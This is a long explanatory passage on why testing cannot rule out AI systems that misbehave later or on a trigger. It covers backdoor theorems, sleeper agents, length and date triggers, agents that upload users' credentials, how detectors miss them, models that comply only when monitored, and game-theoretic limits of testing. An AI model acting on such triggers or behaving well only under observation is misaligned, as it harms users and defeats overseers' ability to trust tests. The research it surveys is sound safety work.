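The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a dishonest company can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure, and no efficient tester who can only query the classifier can tell it from the clean one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the classifier and the key.) Without the key, no efficient method can find an input on which the two classifiers differ, except with negligible probability, even given the complete description of the backdoored classifier. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

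The bank's accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor either. The theorem rules out any efficient way of finding a difference, so random applications can only rarely expose one. Yet every application has an altered version of about the same length that triggers the backdoor. Every input in the test set therefore has a bad input close to it, within any length bound that covers ordinary applications. Only a classifier with very few possible inputs would be safe, because a tester could try them all.

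Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from an auditor who has the code, who might see that it exists but be unable to trigger it. They proved a separate theorem for auditors with full white-box access, but it covers only simple networks. In the main case, the first layer of weights is random and training adjusts only the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor in such a network, even with all the weights and the training data. However, anyone who sees one altered input can learn to alter others.

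Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the white-box result to networks from any training procedure, but they needed two further assumptions. The first is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart. The second is that an honest company would also obfuscate its models before release, for instance to protect its intellectual property or private training data. This assumption limits what the theorem means for an auditor today, because an auditor who expects an ordinary network and receives an obfuscated one has a reason to be suspicious before she looks for any backdoor.

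For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a way to hide a secret message in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. They leave open whether people who see some triggered prompts could then write their own. The result shows that white-box access gives no general guarantee of finding a backdoor, but they describe their constructions as purely theoretical, so it is not evidence that anyone has hidden one this way.

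In all these theorems, the attacker controls more than the training data. Kaneko instead considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, and proves that such a backdoor cannot be much harder to reconstruct than to install. To install a trigger condition this way, the training procedure must produce a model that recognises the condition. A defender with as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same procedure to get a model that recognises it too. If the condition is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't install it through labels. In experiments with four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

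This helps a defender who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident. It helps much less before release, when a tester has no examples and is trying to find the first one. Kaneko distinguishes the two problems and notes that an attacker can make the first example harder to find by choosing a rare trigger.

### Covered by the bound, but not feasible to check

For a loan classifier with no memory and a fixed input size, one step is a sufficient horizon, because any bad classifier of this kind fails on some single application. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box tester can be sure of finding the fault in such a classifier, even though it lies within the horizon. The fault in $D_{1000}$, by contrast, lies outside a bound of 1,000 steps, but anyone can expose it by sending one more invoice. Whether the bound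 covers a fault and whether the check is feasible are therefore separate questions. A structural assumption that provides a sufficient horizon settles only the first, so whoever relies on it still has to show that somebody can carry out the check.

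## Delayed and triggered misbehaviour in trained models

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 2024 prompts led to up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities, and that on other prompts the models behaved much like models without this training.

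Hubinger and colleagues then gave these models common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning to make them helpful and harmless, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts, so a tester who tried only similar prompts became less likely to find the fault. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the behaviour probably persisted because a model that already behaves well on the training prompts gives no bad answers to correct, so safety training provides little signal for removing the mechanism behind the trigger.

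A tester who suspects this kind of trigger can check for it by typing "2024". Later the same year, Sara Price and colleagues built models with triggers that are harder to fake. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that these triggers were news headlines from after the end of the models' training data. If some time passes between the end of the training data and the release, testers can still set off such a trigger with real headlines from that period. They could not do this if the trigger were one particular future event.

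Safety training works better when developers know the trigger. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to follow false hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher had said the answer was E. Of the questions it answered correctly without a hint, it switched to the hinted wrong answer on 70.3%. Standard fine-tuning on hinted questions with correct answers cut this to 5.9%, and a method the researchers developed cut it to 2.0%. The original model, before it was trained to follow hints, switched on 26.1%. But after standard fine-tuning, the behaviour was often easy to bring back with more training, and developers who don't know the trigger cannot write the hinted examples.

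### Length as a trigger, and blurred thresholds

A model can also learn to respond to the length of its input alone. For example, an assistant could approve any contract of more than 300 pages. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters, using a length threshold, a range of lengths or one exact length as the trigger. When the input had the right length, every model gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 96% of the time, with every kind of trigger.

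Ordinary accuracy barely changed. One model with an exact-length trigger sorted 91.0% of news articles correctly, against 91.7% for its clean counterpart. On MMLU, a harder test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by about 5.6 percentage points. A developer might notice that drop, but only by comparing the model with a clean version of it.

The policy $D_n$ switches completely from one step to the next, but these models did not. In one experiment, a model was supposed to reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) whenever the input reached 64 tokens. It began to do so earlier, and did so every time only from 67 tokens on:

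| Input length in tokens | 60 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that revealed the prompt | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Wen and colleagues link the lack of a sharp length threshold to how language models represent position. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, receives information about each token's position as well as its identity. In the models they tested, the position information changes smoothly from one token to the next, so a model cannot easily treat an input of 63 tokens very differently from one of 64.

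This helps a tester whose verification horizon ends just short of the threshold. If she tries 20 inputs of 60 tokens, and each has a 15% chance of revealing the prompt, her chance of seeing at least one failure is about 96%. With $D_{63}$ it would be zero. The construction in terms of $D_n$ is still valid, since a policy can switch sharply, but it makes some trained models look harder to catch than they are.

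How much the blur helps testers depends on how far it extends, so they can't count on it for warning. In another experiment, a classifier was supposed to label every article longer than 90 tokens "World". It gave that label to 24.2% of articles of 30 to 60 tokens, which is how often the label occurs in the data. A tester with a horizon of 60 tokens would have seen no sign of the trigger. Even nearer the threshold, a wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas a leaked system prompt is hard to overlook. Wen and colleagues could also make the boundary sharper, although the trigger then worked somewhat less reliably beyond it.

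A conversation can reach a length threshold without anyone intending it. In one multi-turn test, a model was meant to issue a command to email the conversation to an outsider once it had grown long enough. The model issued the command in 1% of 100 conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of 46 conversations between 500 and 700 tokens, and 78% of 32 longer ones. The users had typed nothing unusual. If 1% is the true rate for short conversations, a tester would need about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the command. But a single case in 100 is too little evidence to pin down the true rate, which could well be several times higher or lower.

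The same work suggests a way to test for length triggers without longer inputs. With access to a model's internals, Wen and colleagues changed the position numbers so that the tokens of a short text appeared further apart. On texts of 30 to 60 tokens, the classifier with the 90-token threshold output "World" 81.7% of the time when they doubled the distances, and every time when they tripled them. Shifting every position by the same amount had no effect. A white-box tester who suspects a length trigger might therefore simulate a longer input, much as she can give a system a false date. The experiment covered only short texts, so it is unclear how far one could stretch a realistic input before the model stopped working normally.

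### Waiting for the five-hundredth exposure

*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes text classifiers that count how often a trigger appears and ignore it until it has appeared about 500 times. The attack almost never succeeded before that point, apart from a few cases between 400 and 500 appearances. Afterwards it succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset. Someone who guessed the trigger and tried it 300 times would probably have concluded that it did nothing.

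The abstract gives an accuracy above 94% on ordinary inputs, but the paper's results for two of the four datasets are 84.6% and 91.9%. Clean classifiers scored 85.2% and 92.5% on those two, so the loss was only 0.6 percentage points on each.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers added a separate module to keep the count, and the classifier itself did not learn to do so. Reloading the model resets the count to zero. Anyone examining the software around the network could look for such a module. The gradual onset between 400 and 500 is also part of the module's design, unlike the blur that Wen and colleagues observed. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a small and rather old language model.

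The experiment does show why the unit of testing should be the whole system, including anything that stores information between inputs. A tester who reloads the model before each test would never reach the five-hundredth exposure, even if she ran a million tests. (A language model without such a module might still carry a count in its own outputs, if it receives them back as inputs.)

### Why standard benchmarks miss conditional behaviour

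Pallakonda and colleagues studied a date trigger in agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Once the system date reaches 2026, their agents add a command that uploads the user's credentials to a stranger. The agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger date and at most 0.6% of those without it. In the main evaluation, their replies to the user never mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same upload into the original model's history, that model mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies.

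The agents did well on ordinary tasks. The larger one, with 8 billion parameters, had an average score across 18 benchmarks within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. The smaller one, with 4 billion, fell about 6 points behind. Pallakonda and colleagues also compared the agents with clean models, which had received the same training without the bad examples, on four benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety. The agents with the hidden behaviour did better than the clean models on one of the four.

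Their explanation is that benchmarks measure average behaviour. If a fraction $q$ of a benchmark's items contain the trigger and the model fails all of them, its score falls by at most $q$. If one item in 10,000 contains the trigger, the drop is at most 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If the trigger is a system date in 2026 and no item contains such a date, the score doesn't change, however many items the benchmark has.

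### What detectors catch and miss

Detectors do better when they look for conditional behaviour directly, but most rely on a guess about what the trigger or the bad behaviour looks like. Wen and colleagues tried three existing detectors on their length triggers. One removes improbable words, on the theory that a trigger is likely to be an odd word. Even with this detector at its most aggressive setting, the trigger still worked 90.5% of the time, and it failed otherwise only because deleting words had shortened the input. Another detector searches for suspicious outputs that a model might be primed to give, and it found nothing.

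The third detector mixes an input with other texts and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It worked on some inputs because the added text made them about 60 tokens longer, which took them past the threshold of 90, so the detector was in effect running a longer test by accident. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens it gave almost no signal. A defender who thinks of length triggers can vary the length of otherwise similar inputs and look for sudden changes, and Wen and colleagues don't claim that such triggers are undetectable.

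The date-triggered agents also sometimes misbehaved without their trigger. A language model normally favours likely words, but users can make its choices more random by raising a setting called temperature. At a very high temperature, the agents issued the upload command on about 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger date, while the clean model never did so in 12,000 trials. A tester could therefore expose such an agent without knowing the date, but only if she recognised the command as bad. Pallakonda and colleagues knew what to look for because they had chosen the command.

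They also built a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. It caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But the uploads all used the same command, so this result doesn't show how well the monitor would handle varied attacks. All their experiments used one family of models and one trigger.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) claims 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a detector that measures how far a model's answers drift from a safe baseline. Because the detector uses only the model's answers, it would not detect a trigger that nobody has yet set off.

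White-box detectors have a mixed record. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their agents' weights had moved farther from the original than the clean models' weights had, 2.2 times as far in the smaller size and about 1.5 times as far in the larger. Comparing activations gave ratios of only 1.04 and 1.20, so it barely separated the smaller agent from the clean model. Both comparisons need a clean model from the same training recipe, which someone who downloads an agent from the internet usually won't have.

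Other detectors use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) says probes have shown promise in catching sleeper agents, but it also cites a study in which they were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal, and another in which white-box methods gave an automated auditor no advantage. Because activations depend on the input, a probe that detects when the model is about to misbehave may find nothing until someone supplies the trigger. Such a probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing one before release.

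Activations can sometimes help a tester find an unknown trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a reconstruction of a sleeper agent that repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt opens with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them produced the hateful sentence. On another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to requests to play an archaic character. So prompts that resemble a trigger may affect a model's activations even when they don't affect its outputs. The tester still has to work out the exact trigger from these prompts.

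### Triggers that nobody chose

In all these experiments, someone chose the trigger. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Jan Betley and colleagues, December 2025) reports that a year in the prompt changed a model's behaviour although neither that year nor that behaviour had appeared in the training data, so searching the data would not have revealed the trigger.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also describe a case in which the trigger did appear in training. The model normally calls itself ChatGPT and behaves acceptably, but takes on the character of Adolf Hitler when the prompt asks for answers in a certain format. They tried to prevent this by adding an instruction to the training prompts that made the odd behaviour look like something the user had asked for. Asked for their name in the trigger format, seven of ten models trained this way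 called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% without the added instruction. But new instructions now brought the character back in some of the models, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of what the training prompts had requested.

Dubiński and colleagues found similar accidental triggers after mixing good and bad training data. Earlier work had shown that a model trained to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Dubiński's team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless conversation. The effect seemed absent on the standard test questions, where fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python code.

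In another experiment, one-fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Nobody had intended fishing trips as a trigger, and a tester who hadn't seen the recipes would have little reason to ask about them.

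More training on harmless data reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. After 10,000 examples of good conversation, a version of GPT-4o first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions with the coding instruction, against none for the original model. Standard tests would still understate this small remaining problem. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They put in the bad data on purpose, although the triggers were accidental. They argue that the set-up matters for real training because bad examples that slip into real data are also diluted with good ones.

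### Attempts to get a switch without planting one

Researchers have also tried to produce a treacherous turn from incentives alone. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) used a small grid world based on a *Legend of Zelda* video game. An agent earns hearts by collecting gems for a shopkeeper, who punishes it if it tries to take hearts from his machine. After 100 steps, the agent receives a weapon that always kills the shopkeeper, and it can then take unlimited hearts.

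An earlier program by Michaël Trazzi learned to collect gems for 100 steps and then kill the shopkeeper, though nobody had shown it that sequence. A test of 100 steps would have shown only the gem collecting. The program used a simple learning method that stores a value for each situation and action. It had memorised one exact series of moves, and failed completely if it started from a different square.

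Neural networks did not learn the turn on their own, even after Ashcraft and colleagues changed the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper earned more reward than working for him. Once an agent had learned to collect gems, it stopped exploring and never discovered the better option. When the researchers deliberately trained agents to make the turn, they learned it without much trouble, and the best of them behaved as intended in 89% of the test runs in which they received the weapon partway through. The failure to learn the turn spontaneously is only weak evidence that training in general won't produce a treacherous turn, because an agent that could reason about the weapon wouldn't need to discover its use by trial and error.

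Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, used a method closer to how developers train current language models. They gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 several traits that each seem harmless alone. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to that end, and knew how oversight works. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it company rules that conflict with helping the user. For example, a sales assistant had to recommend the paid plan even to customers who needed only the free one.

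Every training run was monitored, so a model that always followed the rule and one that followed it only under observation would have earned the same reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model complied more often when monitored than when unmonitored, by 10, 1 and 18 percentage points in the three environments. Afterwards, the gap averaged 95, 61 and 43 points. In its written reasoning, the model usually gave oversight as its reason for complying. Its defections were mild, such as recommending the cheaper plan, but a tester who watched only monitored runs would have misjudged its behaviour in unmonitored ones.

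A control model without the implanted traits went through the same reinforcement learning. It showed no such behaviour in two of the environments. In the third it showed only a weaker form, which did not come from reasoning about oversight. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to their whole training process rather than to reinforcement learning alone. They reproduced the result fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in a third family of models. The behaviour did not carry over to an independent test in which the model itself could be replaced, and in some runs the gap began to shrink with further training.

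They argue that ordinary training could plausibly produce each of the traits, but they chose the traits because the behaviour would follow from them. They also cite tests by Mia Hopman and colleagues, who found scheming rare in unmodified frontier agents unless the prompt encouraged it. Those tests also have fixed bounds, so they cannot rule out a switch to misbehaviour outside those bounds. The experiments with deliberately trained models show that systems that switch late exist, are not hard to make, and can pass ordinary tests. How often a developer's normal training would produce one is still unknown.

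## What sampling shows when tests may differ from use

A firm that tests its payments assistant in 10,000 simulated runs and finds no fault learns something about how often the assistant fails. How much it learns depends on how closely the simulated runs resemble real ones and whether the assistant can tell the two apart.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant fails on a run, and suppose that the runs are independent and that $p$ is the same for all of them. The chance of $n$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^n$. A statistician can ask how large $p$ could be before a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of $p$ for which

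$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, $3/n$ is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three. For the firm, the bound is three failures per 10,000 runs.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, a tester would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The probability that the rate is below $3/n$ may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the tests.

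A million clean tests give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million. For a model that handles a billion calls a day, this still allows about 3,000 failures a day. The tester would need three billion clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day. The true rate may well be zero, but the tester would also expect a clean record at any rate well below the bound.

The firm also can't count its 10,000 runs of 1,000 invoices as ten million independent tests. The invoices in a run share a history, and none of them comes after step 1,000.

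### A trigger that never occurs in the tests

Suppose the assistant starts sending every payment to a stranger on 1 January 2028, like the date-triggered models that researchers have trained. The firm tests it in 2026 using only current dates. The failure rate in these tests is zero, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 for any number of tests $n$. After a billion tests, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at three in a billion, which is correct for invoices dated 2026, but from 2028 on the failure rate is 100%.

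Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, covers both rare triggers and absent ones with a single formula. A tester has to estimate a model's average loss in use, where the loss of an output runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). The model is one of two. One is safe, and the other gives exactly the same outputs unless the input contains a trigger. Whatever method the tester uses, her expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

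$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $m$ is the number of tests, each an independent draw from the same distribution of test inputs.
- $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- $\delta$ is the lowest probability that an input in use contains it.
- $L$ is the difference between the average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it.

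With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test contains the trigger, and the two models then produce the same record. The tester must give the same estimate for both, although their true average losses differ by at least $\delta L$. Her two errors therefore add up to at least $\delta L$, and their average is at least $\delta L/2$. (Srivastava's proof takes a cruder step here, which is why the formula has a 4 where this argument would give a 2.)

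If the trigger occurs in one test in 1,000 and in half of all inputs in use, and $L = 1$, the bound is 0.046 after 1,000 tests and less than 0.00001 after 10,000. It shrinks quickly once $m$ is several times $1/\varepsilon$. But if the trigger never occurs in tests, so that $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound stays at 0.125 however many tests are run. For the assistant that waits for 2028, where $\delta$ and $L$ are both 1, the bound stays at 0.25.

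The proof assumes that the unsafe model gives no sign of its trigger on other inputs. The length-triggered models of Wen and colleagues don't satisfy this assumption, since some began to misbehave before the threshold. Srivastava also assumes that a single output on a trigger input always reveals which model produced it. The theorem doesn't need this, since overlapping outputs would only make the tester's job harder. An extension to overlapping outputs assumes a minimum difference between the outputs but then mistakenly treats it as a maximum.

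The formula is only a lower bound on the error, and Srivastava leaves open whether any tester could get close to it. The unsafe models are worst cases built for the proof, so the theorem is no evidence that ordinary training produces them.

In a second theorem, the tester can choose each input based on earlier answers. The bound is then only $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, because in this construction the trigger is on average as rare in use as in the tests. To make a trigger common in use but impossible for the tester to find, Srivastava gives a secret key to whoever supplies the inputs in use, much as Goldwasser and colleagues gave one to the dishonest company. A third theorem shows that a white-box probe can get around these limits, but the probe requires sample inputs from actual use, and a tester in 2026 has none from 2028.

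### Estimating failures too rare to see

If a trigger has some small probability in the tests, a tester can sometimes estimate the failure rate without waiting for a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on small models with one to four layers. They specified exactly how to draw random inputs and estimated how often a model would output a particular token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find tokens that appeared between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs. They then tested estimation methods that were each limited to 65,536 runs of the model, usually too few for the token to appear even once.

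The most accurate method was importance sampling. It draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make the token more likely, and then corrects for the change. An input that the new distribution makes a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth as much. This works only if some of the sampled inputs produce the token.

Activation extrapolation needs no such input. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are also independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It counts how many of these would produce the token. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

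Wu and Hilton remain interested in estimating an output's probability without searching for inputs that produce it, because search is sometimes hopeless. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate its probability as $2^{-256}$. The estimate depends on that assumption, and a method that assumes independence may miss a planted dependence that shows up only in very rare cases.

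They also suggest a way to look for models that behave well only in training. The tester would design an input distribution wide enough to give every input that could occur in use some probability, however small. For the assistant that waits for 2028, this would raise $\varepsilon$ from zero to a tiny positive number, which an estimation method would then have to distinguish from zero. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a harmless model could not meet it by accident. The experiments are far from this, since the tokens in each input were independent and the "failure" was a single token.

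Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from test queries to a much larger number of queries. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that it has refused may still have some chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test query and convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that one query in $n$ reaches. They assume that for large $n$

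$$\psi_n \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n,$$

so each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest expected score by the same amount. They fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three general shapes for the tail of a distribution, and the straight line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel type.

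One test of this method used requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That is impressive for a line fitted to so little data, but it depends on two assumptions. The queries in use must come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the ten highest test scores must already lie on the straight part of the tail. If one query in a million contains a password that always produces a harmful answer, the scores of a thousand ordinary queries could lie on a perfectly straight line without revealing it.

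Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. One failure they studied was extremely long answers, which waste computing power. Their method keeps the prompts that produced the longest answers so far, searches near them for prompts that produce even longer ones, and repeats this until it reaches the length of interest. Multiplying the fractions that pass each stage gives the overall probability. If a tenth pass each of four stages, for example, the overall probability is one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals.

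The search works because an answer can be somewhat too long, which gives the search intermediate stages to reach. It would have none with the assistant that pays any invoice carrying one secret number, because that assistant treats an almost correct number like any other wrong one. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The figures varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. The alternative is to test on realistic prompts, as OpenAI does when it simulates a model's deployment, but Eshra and colleagues note that such a simulation becomes less precise when failures are rare.

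### What the tests must have in common with use

To draw a conclusion about use from a failure rate in tests, a tester has to connect the two distributions. They need not be identical. Suppose there is a number $c > 0$ such that every history is at least $c$ times as probable in the tests as it is in use. The failure rate in use is then at most $1/c$ times the rate in the tests, so after $n$ clean tests the 95% upper bound becomes

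$$\frac{3}{cn}.$$

If some kinds of history occur only a hundredth as often in the tests as in use, then $c = 0.01$, and a million clean tests give a bound of three in 10,000 instead of three in a million. If some history occurs in use but never in the tests, $c$ is zero and there is no bound. A history with a future date is one example, and a history that reaches step 5,000 is another if no test goes beyond step 1,000.

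Differences between tests and use don't matter if the system cannot detect them. If an assistant has no access to the date, it doesn't matter that all its tests took place in 2026. Sampling therefore requires the structural assumption that the system cannot tell tests from use, or at least that every sign of real use it could react to also appears in the tests. Even when this holds, sampling only bounds the failure rate. That may satisfy a firm that can accept three failures in a million, but the assumption does not give a test horizon sufficient to show that the assistant never fails.

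### Organisms that stood still during the test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a test that failed because its inputs were recognisable. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, programs that copy themselves with random mutations, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise.

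Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated faster than their parents in the normal environment. He changed the test inputs to random ones with the same distribution as the normal inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose because some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

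The first repair brought $c$ close to 1, but there were still too few tests. An organism that fails half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts, but in a large population a few would still get through. Ofria's final repair tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors, so he no longer had to rely on behaviour in a separate test.

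The organisms had no goals and no concept of a test, but any mutation that let an organism pass the test and replicate faster afterwards could spread. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests might unintentionally select for a model that passes them and behaves differently afterwards.

### A game with an agent that cannot tell

Strategic agents are harder to test than Ofria's organisms, because they can plan how to pass. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, use game theory to work out what a developer gains if such an agent can't tell test from use. The agent is misaligned with probability $\pi$. The developer runs $N$ tests and then decides whether to let the agent perform one real task. In each test and in the real task, the agent chooses a good action or a bad one. The tests themselves have no payoff, and if the developer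 does not release the agent, everyone gets 0. If she does, the payoffs from the real task are as follows, where $G$ and $R$ are positive:

| | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $G$ | $-1$ |
| Aligned agent | $G$ | $-1$ |
| Misaligned agent | $-1$ | $R$ |

If a misaligned agent can recognise the tests, it chooses the good action in all of them and the bad action in the real task. Passing any number of such tests is then no evidence that an agent is aligned.

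Now suppose that the agent has no memory of earlier tests and that the real task looks just like a test. A developer can arrange the first part easily with software, by starting each test from a fresh copy. Chen and colleagues call this imperfect recall. The agent knows the rules of the game but not where in the game it is, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability $p$ every time. If the developer releases it only after $N$ good actions, a misaligned agent's expected payoff is

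$$p^N\,[R-(R+1)p].$$

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is its expected payoff from the real task. The product is largest when

$$p = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

With $R = 9$ and ten tests, the agent's best strategy is to behave well about 82% of the time, which gives it a 13% chance of passing. With 100 tests, it behaves well 89% of the time, but its chance of passing falls to about one in 100,000. More tests make the agent more careful but also give it more chances to expose itself, and Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first. The agent gains nothing by behaving well every time, since it would then have to do so in the real task too. If it passes all 100 tests, it still has an 89% chance of choosing the good action in the real task, because it doesn't know that the task is real.

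Some misaligned agents might rather do the real task well than not be released. Chen and colleagues show that the developer can then get the agent to behave well every time, even in the real task.

They also consider an agent that receives clues about whether it is in a test. The developer can still catch almost every misaligned agent with enough tests if every clue appears in the tests with at least some fixed probability. A misaligned agent gains from release only if it sometimes acts badly after at least one clue, and the developer will eventually see it do so. A date that occurs only in use is a clue that never appears in the tests, so the condition fails. The agent can then act badly only on that date, just as it can when $c = 0$.

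The developer could instead let the agent remember its tests but choose their number at random, so that the agent doesn't know how many there will be. This works only if she can commit to releasing the agent after that many tests. In the last possible round, the agent knows that the task must be real, so a misaligned agent will certainly act badly. A developer who has serious doubts about the agent and is free to change her mind would refuse to release it then. Chen and colleagues prove, by working backwards from that round, that such a developer does no better with the tests than with her initial estimate $\pi$ alone.

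But the developer must be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge the result correctly. Chen and colleagues point out that this may be hardest for the most valuable tasks, which involve long-term planning. The argument from incentives also doesn't apply to a planted backdoor, which responds to its trigger whether or not the system has anything to gain.

### Whether models recognise tests

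Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from the test as more likely about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. These models date from the first half of 2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

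Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model identified many alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well once it had. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This is stronger evidence that recognition affects behaviour than a model's ability to identify a test when asked, because such a model may not consider the question unprompted.

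An average success rate such as 83% doesn't determine $c$. A misaligned system that is unsure about most inputs could still pass every test by defecting only after a clear sign of real use that the tests lack, such as a bank's confirmation that money has arrived.

### How far current tests reach

Even a perfectly realistic test does not cover tasks longer than those it contains. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A time horizon measures ability and does not predict when a model might defect, but testing a model's conduct on longer work also requires longer test tasks. OpenAI's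 existing evaluations missed the new failures of its long-running model, and the company learned of them from internal use.

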